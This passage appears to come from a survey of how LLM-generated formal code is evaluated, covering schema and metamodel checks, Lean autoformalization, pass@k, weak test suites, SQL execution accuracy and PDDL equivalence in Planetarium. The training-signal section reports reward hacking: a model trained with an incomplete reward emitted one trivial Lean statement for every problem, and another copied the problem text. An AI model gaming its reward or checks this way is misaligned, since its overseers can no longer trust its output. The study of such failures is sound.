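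A type checker works upwards from the smallest parts of an expression. It determines that `borrowed_on` is a date and 5 an integer, finds no rule that lets `>` compare the two, and rejects the expression. How much it catches depends on how finely the types divide the data. If the schema gave member IDs and book IDs different types, the checker would also reject the comparison of `member_id` with `book_id`.

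Schema validation varies more from tool to tool. *SLMFix* (Fu, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), which trains a small model to repair generated code, parses each SQL query, extracts its table and column names, and checks that the schema contains them. A check that only looks for each name somewhere in the schema would accept `SELECT borrowed_on FROM members`, which PostgreSQL rejects because the column belongs to `loans`. The *SLMFix* validator for Ansible, a language for configuring computers, is more thorough. It checks argument types, confirms that required arguments are present, and rejects mutually exclusive ones.

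Metamodel conformance requires an extra step, because a program first has to turn the parsed text into an instance model, a network of objects with attribute values and links. Chen, Babikian and Hernández López (2026), in *Metamodel-Guided LLM Decoding for Consistent DSL Generation*, describe a DSL by a grammar G, a metamodel M and a set C of written constraints. They call an instance model I consistent if

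```
I conforms to M,  and  c(I) = true for every constraint c in C
```

I conforms to M if every object belongs to a class that M defines, every link joins objects of classes that M allows it to join, and the number of links stays within M's limits, called multiplicities. The constraints in C express rules that classes and multiplicities cannot. For example, no term in a taxonomy may be its own ancestor, and every step in a flowchart must be reachable from the start.

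### A repair that conforms and answers the wrong question

Suppose the library moves its records to a graph database, which stores objects as nodes and connects them by directed relationships. The domain model has three relations:

```
(:Member {name})-[:BORROWED]->(:Book {title})
(:Member {name})-[:RESERVED]->(:Book {title})
(:Author {name})-[:WROTE]->(:Book {title})
```

The librarian asks who has borrowed *Emma*, and the model writes:

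```cypher
MATCH (m:Member)-[:LOANED]->(b:Book {title: 'Emma'})
RETURN DISTINCT m.name
```

The query parses, since the grammar allows any identifier after the colon. A schema check rejects it because the domain model has no relation `LOANED`. Chen, Ozsoy and colleagues (2026) point out in *CypherGuard* that a Cypher query with an undeclared relation raises no error and returns no data. Without the schema check, the librarian would see an empty list and might conclude that nobody had borrowed the book.

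A repair step now has to replace `LOANED` with something the domain model contains. `WROTE` is out of the question because it starts from an author. `BORROWED` and `RESERVED` both lead from a member to a book, so the check cannot choose between them. If the repair step picks `RESERVED`, the query becomes:

```cypher
MATCH (m:Member)-[:RESERVED]->(b:Book {title: 'Emma'})
RETURN DISTINCT m.name
```

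This query conforms fully and lists the people who reserved the book. The repair has also made the fault harder to detect, because a list of real members will not arouse suspicion as an empty list might have.

Chen, Ozsoy and colleagues describe a query that uses the right relation but returns the wrong answer. A model was asked how many countries Germany has diplomatic relations with, and its query matched `hasDiplomaticRelationWith` without a direction, which seems natural for a mutual relation. But the database stores each such relation in both directions, so the query counted every partner twice. The schema does not record this duplication. Their system detects it by measuring the stored data, and then makes the query directed. In their classification of Cypher errors, 28 of the 32 types leave the query executable.

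One remedy is to keep checking the output against the original request during repair. The method in *Metamodel-Guided Model Generation with Layered Constraints* (2025) checks domain rules and task requirements separately and reapplies the task requirements after each repair. In the library example, a requirement that the answer depend on loans would have caught the switch to reservations. Someone has to write that requirement, which then serves as a partial oracle.

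### How many wrong programs a conformance check catches

Chen, Babikian and Hernández López measured parsing, conformance to the domain model and correctness on the same outputs. Two of their four benchmarks, CLEVR and Block, contain programs that can run. In CLEVR, the language model translates a question about a picture, such as "What color is the cube?", into a chain of operations that selects objects and reads off a property. Its 17 constraints require, among other things, that the chain has one start and one end and that each operation receives the right kind of input. In Block, the language model translates descriptions of coloured blocks into logical formulas, subject to 11 constraints. A program that violates the domain model scores zero, and any other program counts as correct if running it gives the expected result.

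The table compares OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which generated code without constraints, with the open model Llama 3.3 70B under two kinds of constrained decoding. One enforces only the grammar. The other also discards any newly generated part that would make conformance impossible and samples again.

| Model and decoding | Benchmark | Parsed | Conformed | Right result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, unconstrained | CLEVR | 100% | 82.9% | 82.2% |
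| GPT-5.5, unconstrained | Block | 99.2% | 95.5% | 57.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, grammar | CLEVR | 99.8% | 58.2% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, grammar | Block | 100% | 94.9% | 51.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, grammar and domain model | CLEVR | 99.9% | 77.0% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, grammar and domain model | Block | 100% | 99.4% | 52.2% |

On CLEVR, 17.8% of GPT-5.5's programs were wrong and 17.1% violated the domain model, so the conformance check caught 96% of the wrong programs. On Block, 42.1% were wrong but only 4.5% violated the domain model, so the check caught 11%. The conformance rate was higher on Block even though far more of the programs were wrong.

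The Llama rows show the same contrast in the gains from stricter decoding, which changes only programs that don't already conform, so any improvement must come from those programs. On CLEVR, conformity rose by 18.8 points and correctness by 13.7, so nearly three in four of the newly conforming programs were correct. On Block, the gains were 4.5 and 0.7 points, or about one in six. The CLEVR result slightly overstates the value of the check, because a third of the questions ask for a judgment and a wrong program can reach the right answer by chance.

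A conformance check can also reject correct programs, though here it almost never did. In 5,400 paired comparisons on CLEVR, the stricter decoding did worse than the grammar alone only once. In that case, the model had given a node such a large ID that it caused an integer overflow in the verifier, which then rejected a valid program.

### Validity by construction

An evaluator can also guarantee validity after the language model has finished writing, by having a program build the final file. In *LLM-enabled Instance Model Generation*, Pan, Petrovic and colleagues (2025) gave language models a metamodel and a written specification and asked for a matching instance model, for example of a circuit board with its processors and the applications that run on them. They collected 26 metamodels, had ChatGPT draft the specifications, corrected these by hand, and built a reference instance model for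 each. They used two cases as examples in the prompt and the other 24 as the test.

They used four main measures. The validity rate is the share of generated files that a modelling tool can load, which requires correct file syntax and agreement with the metamodel. Grammatical accuracy is the share of generated elements (objects, attributes and associations) that the metamodel permits. Semantic precision is the share of generated elements that the reference model also contains, and semantic recall is the share of the reference model's elements that the language model generated.

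At first the models wrote the files directly in XMI, a verbose and deeply nested XML format. Most of the files failed to load, often because the schema declaration was missing or wrong, so Pan and colleagues repaired those declarations by hand to find any other errors. They then asked the models for a flat list of objects and links in JSON and wrote a compiler to convert it to XMI.

| Model | Valid, direct XMI | Valid after hand repair | Valid, via compiler | Grammatical accuracy | Semantic precision | Semantic recall |
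|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 59% | 100% | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| o1-preview | 8% | 46% | 100% | 96% | 91% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20% | 46% | 100% | 90% | 84% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 4% | 100% | 88% | 74% | 74% |

The validity rate is 100% because of how the compiler works. It creates an object only if the metamodel defines its class and the class is not abstract, and it skips anything else and logs the mismatch. A language model could invent half its classes and the file would still load, with half the system missing. The validity rate is therefore no measure of the language model, just as the parse rate is no measure of it under grammar masking. The skipped elements lower grammatical accuracy and, if the specification asked for them, recall.

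Llama 3.1 70B had a different fault. It found nearly as many of the required elements as GPT-4o, but its precision was 11 points lower because it added elements that were not in the specification. An addition that the metamodel permits will pass any conformance check. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering Diagrams* (Rahmanian, Sami and Yu, 2026), a review of 64 studies, lists invented elements and semantic inaccuracies among the common limitations. Pan and colleagues' figures come from 24 cases and from models that are now old, so the direct-XMI results in particular probably understate what current models can do.

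### Retries and excluded models

In *From Text to DSL*, Baber, Hili and colleagues (2026) tested 39 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on a DSL for describing the data behind a website. The prompt contained the grammar, an example and a short request, such as one for an online ice cream parlour. A parser checked each output, and an added layer checked for references to types that did not exist, impossible inheritance and malformed subset relations. If an output failed, the script sent the error message back to the model and asked again, up to a fixed number of attempts. The first attempt ran at the model's usual temperature and the later ones at 0.1.

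Only 26 of the 39 models produced at least one valid output. Three experts scored their outputs from 1 to 5 each on semantic correctness, concept identification, completeness and advanced features, for a maximum of 20. Several models with 7 or 12 billion parameters scored as well as larger ones, and Baber and colleagues conclude that small open models can be practical for this work.

With retries, "valid" means that at least one attempt succeeded. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, the chance of this in N attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^N. With five attempts, a model that writes valid code 30% of the time passes in 83% of cases, and error messages may raise that further. This pass rate is reasonable for evaluating a product that will also retry, but it is a poor measure of how often the model writes valid code on a single attempt, because success on the first attempt and success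 on the last count the same.

Leaving out the 13 failed models has a larger effect on the semantic scores, which cover only the outputs that passed the static check. Suppose the 26 models that passed averaged 14 points out of 20. If the other 13 had received the lowest possible score of 4, the average over all 39 would be 10.7. The true average could be higher, since Baber and colleagues mention missing semicolons as a typical error, and an expert can easily read and score a data model that lacks a semicolon.

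The experts' scores also measure more than faithfulness to the request, because the prompt told the models to expand on the user's idea and the experts gave credit for extras such as customer ratings and discounts. An unrequested `Discount` class would raise a model's score from the experts but lower its precision in the study by Pan and colleagues, who told their models to include only what the scenario stated. The published charts cover only the ice cream parlour, so the ranking of the models may not hold for other requests.

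### Well-typed theorems that say something else

The proof language Lean has one of the strictest type checkers in use. A theorem in Lean is a type and its proof is a program of that type, so the type checker can certify a whole proof. If people have fixed the statement in advance, Lean's acceptance of the proof is excellent evidence of success. In statement autoformalization, however, the language model translates the theorem statement from mathematical prose into Lean and leaves the proof as a placeholder called `sorry`. Lean can then check that the statement is well formed and well typed, but not that it matches the original theorem.

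*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the extreme value theorem as an example: every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. A faithful translation ends with the first of these two lines, and a wrong one might end with the second:

```lean
∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

The first line means that a single point x is at least as high as every other point. The second means only that for each y there is some x at least as high, which is trivially true because x can be y itself. Another wrong version omits the condition that K is not empty, which makes the theorem false. Lean accepts all three as statements. A system that proves the trivial version has a valid proof, but not of the intended theorem. In a pilot study in the same paper, 19% of the translations of graduate-level analysis changed the original meaning in some way.

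The drift can also come from a library's conventions. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) includes a textbook statement that a nonempty set of real matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The Lean version looks like a literal translation. But Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition without containing the identity. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) lists cruder ways to pass: an empty file, a definition that sets the concept equal to `True`, a correct definition with no theorem after it, a placeholder hidden inside a definition, and a statement missing half of its claim.

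According to *ProofBridge* (2025), acceptance by the type checker is the standard measure in this field. Zhang and colleagues also measured faithfulness, on 227 statements from four university textbooks. A translation counted as faithful if it compiled and the language models GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored it at least 9 out of 10. On a separate random sample, this rule agreed with the majority of three human reviewers in 54 of 59 cases.

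| System | Compiled | Accepted as faithful | Accepted, given that it compiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% | 83% |
| GPT-5.2 with compiler feedback | 89.4% | 55.9% | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 with feedback, search and a drafting tool | 87.2% | 57.7% | 66% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% | 87% |

Compiler feedback let GPT-5.2 correct its statements until Lean accepted them. This raised the number of faithful translations from 45 to 127, but it also raised the number that compiled and failed the faithfulness test from 9 to 76. A run could end as soon as the statement compiled, and although the model was prompted to check the meaning first, nothing enforced this. Among runs with feedback, 82.9% of those with one or two steps ended in a faithful statement, compared with 11.5% of those with 19 to 24 steps.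 Difficult statements take longer, which must explain part of the decline, but a long repair also gives the model more chances to weaken a statement until it compiles.

For the version with all the tools, three reviewers read every translation that compiled but failed the test. They confirmed 54 of the 67 as mistranslations and judged the other 13 faithful. Mistranslations therefore account for at least 23.8 of the 29.5 percentage points between the version's compilation rate and its test pass rate.

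The newer models' gaps of 11.0 and 12.8 points have a different cause. GPT-5.2, their only judge, often rejected correct but unusual translations. A review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol classified only 4 of the 54 rejected translations as errors, and Lean proofs showed that nine pairs of translations that GPT-5.2 had graded differently were equivalent. One reviewer was judging its own output, and the review missed about one error in six on cases with human labels. Still, the compile rate seems to overstate faithfulness much less for the newest models than for GPT-5.2 with its tools, at least on textbook statements that they may have seen in training. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, so the real gap could be somewhat larger.

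A semantic check during repair reduces drift. In *Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback* (2025), a model's consistency rate on ProverBench, a set of formal mathematics problems, was 75.7% when the model could consult only a syntax check and 89.8% when it could also consult a semantic check.

The stricter criterion can also reverse a ranking. *FormaRL* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of training the small model Qwen2.5-Coder 7B to translate theorems into Lean. After training on 25,200 example translations, 20.4% of its statements passed Lean and 7.5% also passed a language model's check of the meaning. After reinforcement learning, which uses a program's scores to make high-scoring outputs more likely, 18.6% passed Lean and 9.6% passed both. On a set of undergraduate problems, the language model judge accepted only 79% of the correct translations and rejected only 80% of the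 deliberately altered ones.

### Why a static check is a weak training signal

The weakness of a static check is clearer in reinforcement learning than in evaluation, because the model learns to exploit whatever the check misses. Rewarding every accepted program, as Biagiola and colleagues did, favours the ones that are easiest to write, whether or not they fit the request.

Huang and colleagues observed this when they removed the meaning check from their reward. The model soon produced the same simple, unrelated statement for every problem, and it always passed Lean. When they removed only the Lean check, the model copied the text of the problem into its answer. The judge correctly found the copy consistent with the problem, but it was not a formal statement. Their full reward is 1 only for a statement that passes both checks. *ReForm* (2025) uses the same rule and adds rewards for accurate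 criticism of the model's own drafts.

Fu and colleagues combine the two signals by weights. In SLMFix, a large model writes a program, a static validator looks for errors, and a small model with 0.5 billion parameters repairs the program if there are any. The small model's reward for the i-th program in a training batch is

```
rᵢ = (1 − p) · vᵢ + p · sᵢ
```

where vᵢ is 1 if the program passes the validator and 0 otherwise, sᵢ is a similarity score between 0 and 1, and p is the share of the batch that passes. For Ansible, the similarity score is the average share of a reference program's settings that the output reproduces with the same values.

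Early in training, p might be 0.2. A valid program unrelated to the request then gets a reward of 0.8, so the model learns to write valid code. Once p reaches 0.95, the same program gets only 0.05, while a valid program with a similarity of 0.4 gets 0.43. The reward for validity shrinks as valid programs become more common and grows again if they become rarer.

To test the mixture of signals, Fu and colleagues also trained the repair model with each one alone. They evaluated it on Ansible programs generated by two small models, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

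| Reward for the repair model | Qwen: passed validator | Qwen: similarity | Llama: passed validator | Llama: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 19.6% | 0.201 | 19.0% | 0.233 |
| Validator only | 99.0% | 0.206 | 99.5% | 0.235 |
| Similarity only | 22.5% | 0.405 | 19.6% | 0.360 |
| Both | 94.3% | 0.346 | 92.8% | 0.356 |

With the validator as the only reward, the pass rate rose from about 20% to 99%, but similarity to the reference hardly changed. A static check alone would have made the repair model look almost perfect. Rewarding only similarity had the opposite effect, probably because one argument of the wrong type makes the whole program invalid but barely lowers its similarity. Compared with the validator alone, the mixed reward lowered validity by about five points for Qwen and seven for Llama, but achieved most of the gain in similarity.

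The similarity score is a fairly strict substitute for correctness. Fu and colleagues compared it with execution on SQL queries from three models, and the two methods agreed on 73% to 78% of the queries. Where they disagreed, 630 queries returned the right result but differed in form from the reference, while 122 matched the reference but returned a wrong result. They made no such comparison for Ansible, so the table shows how closely the repaired programs resemble the references, but not how many of them would configure a computer correctly.

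## Running the code: tests, simulations and equivalence checks

The static checks described so far accept valid queries and well-typed theorems that don't express what the requester wanted. An evaluator who runs the code can compare its behavior with the intended behavior, at least for the inputs used.

### Three meanings of "execution-based"

Papers use "execution-based evaluation" for three criteria that differ greatly in strictness. The most lenient requires only that the code runs without an error. A stricter one, checked by test suites, requires the code to produce the expected outputs on chosen inputs. The strictest requires the code to be equivalent to a reference solution, meaning that the two agree on every input.

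Suppose the librarian asks for a Python function that computes the fee for a late book, at 20 cents a day up to a limit of 5 euros. A model gives three answers:

```python
# Answer A
def late_fee(days):
    return 0.20 * days

# Answer B
def late_fee(days):
    return min(0.20 * days, 5)

# Answer C
def late_fee(days):
    return min(days / 5, 5)
```

All three run without an error. Answer A is wrong because it omits the limit, and B and C are right. Four possible tests give these verdicts:

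| Test | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| `late_fee(5) == 1` | passes | passes | passes |
| `late_fee(10) == 2` | passes | passes | passes |
| `late_fee(40) == 5` | fails | passes | passes |
| `late_fee(3) == 0.6` | fails | fails | passes |

An evaluator who uses only the tests for 5 and 10 days accepts the wrong answer, which fails the test for 40 days. The test for 3 days also rejects answer B, because Python stores 0.2 as a binary fraction that is very slightly off and computes three times that as 0.6000000000000001. The difference is too small for a library to charge, so the test should allow a small tolerance. With that tolerance, B and C are equivalent. Arithmetic proves this, because 0.20 × days and days / 5 are the same number, but tests on a few inputs could not.

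The name of a score does not always show which criterion the evaluators applied. *Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models* (Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu) compares ways of generating formal descriptions of the actions available to a planner. Its "executability" score is the share of outputs that a parser accepts, so the outputs don't have to run. In one pipeline, 92.7% of the outputs passed after up to three corrections, but the preconditions of the generated actions reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 63.6% against the reference.

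### The execution pipeline

An evaluation script combines the extracted code with the libraries and data it needs. It then runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits memory and usually blocks the network, because generated code may delete files or contact real services. The script supplies the inputs, stops the program if it exceeds a time limit, and compares the results with the expected ones.

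The sandbox, the time limit and the method of comparing outputs can each change the verdict. A correct program fails if the sandbox lacks a library that it imports. A correct but slow program fails under a short time limit, but may pass on a faster machine. When comparing outputs, evaluators have to decide whether the order of a list matters and how much rounding error to allow.

Evaluators also have to decide how to count runs that time out. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) computed its rates only over the tasks that finished. In one run, GPT-4.1-mini matched the reference on 40 of 56 finished tasks, or 71.4%. Counting the four timeouts as failures lowers the rate to 66.7%.

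### Several attempts per task: pass@k

The usual summary of such an evaluation is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k outputs for a task passes all its tests. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper by Chen, Tworek and colleagues that introduced the HumanEval tasks, made the measure standard. An evaluator could draw k outputs and record whether any passed, but the result would depend heavily on luck. The paper instead generates a larger number n of outputs, counts the c that pass, and computes the share of all possible selections of k outputs that contain at least one success:

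```
pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
```

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

Suppose a model writes ten programs for each of two tasks, and three pass on each. Its pass@1 is 30%. Of the 252 ways to choose five of the ten programs for a task, 21 contain only failures, so its pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 91.7%. Another model writes six passing programs for one task and none for the other. Its pass@1 is also 30%, but its pass@5 is 100% on the first task and 0% on the second, an average of 50%. When k is greater than 1, pass@k therefore depends on both how many programs pass and how widely the passes are spread over the tasks.

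The simpler formula 1 − (1 − c/n)^k gives 83.2% for the first model. It treats the measured 30% as the exact success rate, and on average it underestimates pass@k for any k above 1.

A pass@5 score is relevant to a user who has tests and can pick out the program that passes. A user with five candidate functions and no tests has to guess, so pass@1 describes their chances better.

### What execution adds, and what it misses

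Running the code exposes faults that depend on data or time, such as division by zero, an endless loop, or the subquery in output 3 that returned too many rows. How much a crash check catches by itself varies greatly between languages. In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 translate written problems into formal specifications for a solver, and sorted the wrong outputs by whether they ran.

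| Kind of specification | Wrong outputs | Failed to run | Ran, with a wrong result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic (SMT-LIB) | 1,088 | 131 | 957 (88%) |
| Scheduling and other constraint problems (MiniZinc) | 220 | 134 | 86 (39%) |
| Planning (PDDL) | 187 | 0 | 187 (100%) |

Checking only for crashes would have caught 61% of the wrong outputs in MiniZinc but none in PDDL. Likewise, when Vaccarino and colleagues let the models repair only specifications that had failed to run, accuracy rose by 10.7 percentage points on the constraint problems and hardly changed on the logic and planning problems. For logic and constraint problems, they counted a specification as right if it led to the right answer, so some accepted specifications may still misstate the problem. A logic question has only three possible answers (true, false and uncertain), so a wrong specification is fairly likely to give the right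 one by chance.

Comparing a program's outputs with the expected ones catches many of the remaining faults, but only those that affect the output. The *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) inserts bugs into working programs and asks models to repair them with as few edits as possible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex passed the unit tests at almost the same rate, 75.7% and 76.1%, but their edit precision, roughly the share of edited lines that the repair needed, was 71.8% and 39.7%. GPT-5.1-Codex often rewrote large parts of the program despite the instruction to make few edits. Unit tests cannot detect this because the rewritten program gives the same outputs as a minimal repair would.

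### Wrong programs that pass the tests

HumanEval's 164 tasks came with fewer than eight tests each on average. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the EvalPlus framework, showed how much these tests missed. In one example, the task is to return the common elements of two lists, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's program sorted the elements, then removed duplicates by converting them to a set, which does not preserve order in Python, and back to a list. The output happened to stay sorted on the original tests, but for two lists containing 6, 8 and 1 the program returned 8, 1, 6.

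EvalPlus first asks a language model for interesting inputs and then mutates them, for instance by changing a number or removing a list element, to produce many more. A reference solution supplies the expected outputs. The test suite, HumanEval+, has about 80 times as many tests as HumanEval, and it lowered the pass rates of models at the time by up to 28.9%. Both benchmarks are now mainly of historical interest as measures of leading models, but later benchmarks adopted the practice of generating extra tests.

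Weak tests inflate pass@k more as k grows. Suppose a model never solves a task, but 5% of its programs pass the tests anyway. Its pass@1 is 5%, and its pass@100 is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%.

Recent benchmarks have stronger tests, and a few audits have estimated how many wrong programs still pass. In one of two such audits in the *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, programmers with more than five years of Python experience read 100 patches that had passed the tests and found no errors. With a sample of that size, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%.

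The other audit concentrated on the riskier patches, those that had passed the tests but differed from the reference repair. Its 216 patches were for problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark built from programming contests. The evaluators submitted them to the online judge of LeetCode, a programming exercise site, which runs its own hidden tests. The judge rejected four, a false-acceptance rate of 1.85%. Given the sample size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to almost 5%. The audit may also have undercounted faulty patches, since LeetCode's judge is itself a test suite and may miss some.

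For code that models write from scratch, the same paper cites a false-acceptance rate of 6.5% in a sample of 101 LiveCodeBench examples. The difference is believable because a repair starts from a nearly correct program and has fewer opportunities to go wrong. The four rejected patches had an average edit precision of 0.25, compared with 0.45 for the accepted ones, which fits this explanation. Researchers in automated repair call a test-passing patch "plausible" until someone establishes that it is correct.

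These audits rely on expected outputs that are already known. Without them, an evaluator can still run the code and judge whether each result makes sense. In *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification*, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) have a language model derive different scenarios from the request and write inputs for each. They run the program on these inputs and ask the model, without showing it the code, whether each pair of input and output fits the request. The program's score is the share of pairs the model approves, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict.

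Hiding the code prevents the model from following the code's logic instead of the request. In one example, Alice and Bob take turns in a coin game and Alice moves first. A model that could see the faulty program judged it correct that Bob wins with the given coins, but when it saw only the request, the input and the answer "Bob", it identified the contradiction. On two sets of contest problems, the method improved agreement with the true labels, measured by a correlation coefficient, by up to 39% over asking the model to reason about the code. The method discards inputs that crash the program, because the input might be invalid, so a program that crashes only on unusual but legitimate inputs can get a perfect score.

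### Right programs that fail the tests

A test that depends on a detail the request left open can also reject correct code. The 3-day test for the late fee depended on the last binary digit. Other tests require a particular order of results, the exact wording of an error message, or a helper function with a certain name. Test suites taken from real software repositories are especially prone to this, because developers wrote them for one particular patch.

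Adding tests does not solve this problem and can make it worse, because each new test may require something incidental. EvalPlus limits the risk by attaching a contract to each task, which states the conditions that valid inputs must meet, so that a program does not fail on input it was never meant to handle. The expected outputs must also be correct. Liu and colleagues found mistakes in several of HumanEval's reference solutions, and a test derived from a faulty solution rejects correct programs.

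### Matching queries by text or by result

Text-to-SQL research, in which models translate questions into database queries, has long used two criteria that err in opposite directions. One compares the generated query with a reference query, either as text or clause by clause. For the librarian's request about members with more than five loans in 2025, a model might join the two tables instead of nesting one query in another:

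```sql
SELECT m.name
FROM members m JOIN loans l ON l.member_id = m.member_id
WHERE l.borrowed_on BETWEEN '2025-01-01' AND '2025-12-31'
GROUP BY m.member_id, m.name
HAVING COUNT(*) > 5;
```

This query returns the same names as output 5 on any database with this schema, apart from their order, but it fails a textual match.

The other criterion, execution accuracy, runs both queries on a database and compares the rows. It accepts the join, but it also accepts a version that groups by `m.name` alone when no two members in the test data share a name. If two members called Ana Silva each borrowed three books, the faulty version adds up their loans and lists a person who does not qualify.

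Matching against a reference can also accept a wrong query, as it sometimes did in the *SLMFix* comparison. A clause-by-clause match can do this when it ignores the values in a query, such as the year.

Running both queries on several databases makes it less likely that a wrong query matches the reference query's result by coincidence. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, generate many random databases and keep a small set that distinguishes the reference query from slightly altered versions of it. A database with two members of the same name would be useful in such a set. The method still samples inputs, and sampling can't be avoided altogether, because no algorithm can decide for every pair of SQL queries whether they are equivalent.

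### Planetarium: equivalence as a graph problem

In a more restricted language, a program can sometimes decide equivalence exactly. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) includes such a test for planning problems written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). Automated planners read PDDL and search for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Each task has two files. The domain file defines the predicates and actions, such as picking up a block, and the problem file lists the objects, the initial facts and the facts that must be true at the end. In Planetarium, the model receives the domain file and an English description, and writes the problem file.

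Suppose block a is on block b, and the request is to reverse the stack. A correct problem file contains these lines:

```lisp
(:objects a b)
(:init (arm-empty) (clear a) (on a b) (on-table b))
(:goal (on b a))
```

A model that confuses the order might write `(:goal (on a b))` instead. The file parses and uses only predicates that the domain defines. A planner succeeds with an empty plan because the goal is already true at the start, and a validator would confirm that this plan meets the stated goal. Both tools use only the generated file, not the English request, so their success shows only that the file describes some solvable problem.

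Zuo and colleagues therefore compare the file with a reference. Let I be the set of facts true at the start and G the set of goal states, meaning the states in which every goal fact holds. With the same domain file, two problems are equivalent if some one-to-one renaming f of the objects gives

```
f(I₁) = I₂   and   f(G₁) = G₂
```

The test turns each problem into a graph. Every object and every fact becomes a node. Edges connect each fact to the objects it mentions, with labels for the predicate, the object's position in the fact, and whether the fact belongs to the start or the goal. Without the position labels, `(on a b)` and `(on b a)` would look the same. Two problems match if their graphs are isomorphic, meaning that their nodes correspond one-to-one with all connections and labels preserved.

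Before comparing goals, the algorithm adds to each one every fact that holds in all goal states reachable from the start, because people write the same goal with more or fewer facts. With only two blocks, `(on b a)` implies that a is on the table, b is clear and the arm is empty, so a file that lists these facts is equivalent to one that omits them. With a third block, none of these facts would follow, since a could be on the third block, and the third block could be on b or in the arm. Zuo and colleagues wrote an efficient procedure for adding the implied facts in each of their three domains, which involve stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. The whole test takes about 12 milliseconds per problem.

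The start and the goal must be in the same graph. In the example, the start of the wrong file is identical to the start of the right one, and its goal becomes the right goal if a and b swap names. Each part matches on its own, but no single renaming works for both, so the test correctly rejects the file. Some requests, such as "make a tower of height 3", do not specify particular objects, and for these the algorithm compares the starts and the goals separately.

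### Results on Planetarium since 2024

GPT-4o's results made the benchmark well known. Of the problem files GPT-4o generated, 96.1% were parseable and 94.4% solvable, but only 24.8% were equivalent to the reference. Part of this gap arose because models often gave the objects types, as other versions of the same domains do, although the domain file in the prompt defined none. Accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored types. A static check against the domain file could have found these errors without a reference.

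These scores are from a 2024 model. In *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in Off-the-Shelf LLMs*, Vyas, Graux and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models of that generation on 13,203 Planetarium problems. The best reached about 32%. GPT-4o-mini had the highest parse rate of the 20 but one of the lowest equivalence rates.

Rosa and colleagues tested newer models on small samples of 60 problems. A model could revise its file up to twice after feedback from a parser, a domain checker, a planner and a language model acting as critic. None of these four sources had access to the reference.

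| Model, after repair | Parsed | Solvable | Equivalent to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 65.0% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 93.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Opus 4.7 reached 96.7% and GPT-5.5 reached 93.2% on the first attempt, so most of the improvement over GPT-4o comes from translating these problems much better, and little of it comes from repair.

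In the same study, the scores depend heavily on completing the goals. Rosa and colleagues also applied a structural comparison, which allows different object names but requires the same list of facts. GPT-5.5 scored 81.4% on it and Opus 4.7 scored 76.7%, so nearly a quarter of Opus's files were equivalent to the reference but structured differently. On problems with durations and numeric quantities, for which nobody has written an equivalence test, the structural match was 6.7% for GPT-5.5 and 25.0% for Opus 4.7, even though a planner solved nearly all their files. The true correctness rates on these problems could be much higher, but how much higher cannot be determined from the data.

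Vaccarino and colleagues ran a larger sample of 300 problems, 100 from each domain, without repair. Sonnet 4.6 scored 79.7% and Haiku 4.5 scored 58.0%. When they read the failures, they found that many came from errors in the benchmark. The English text contradicts the reference file in half of the floor-tile problems (3,086 of 6,172). One template error puts the robot's name where its position should be, as in "The robot is at tile robot1", and another reverses every statement about which tile is above or to the right of another. The models translated the incorrect text faithfully, so the equivalence test correctly marked their output as different from the reference.

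The sample contained 58 such problems, and no model solved any of them, so the highest possible score was 80.7%. Sonnet solved 239 of the other 242. After Vaccarino and colleagues corrected the texts of the 58 problems, Sonnet solved 49 of them and Haiku 52. If the 2024 evaluation used the same texts, the errors would have limited every model to roughly 80%, which accounts for little of GPT-4o's shortfall. The errors mattered more as the models improved, and they account for nearly all of Sonnet's shortfall. An evaluator who saw only Sonnet's score of 79.7% would have concluded that it misunderstood one problem in five.

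### Simulation when several solutions are right

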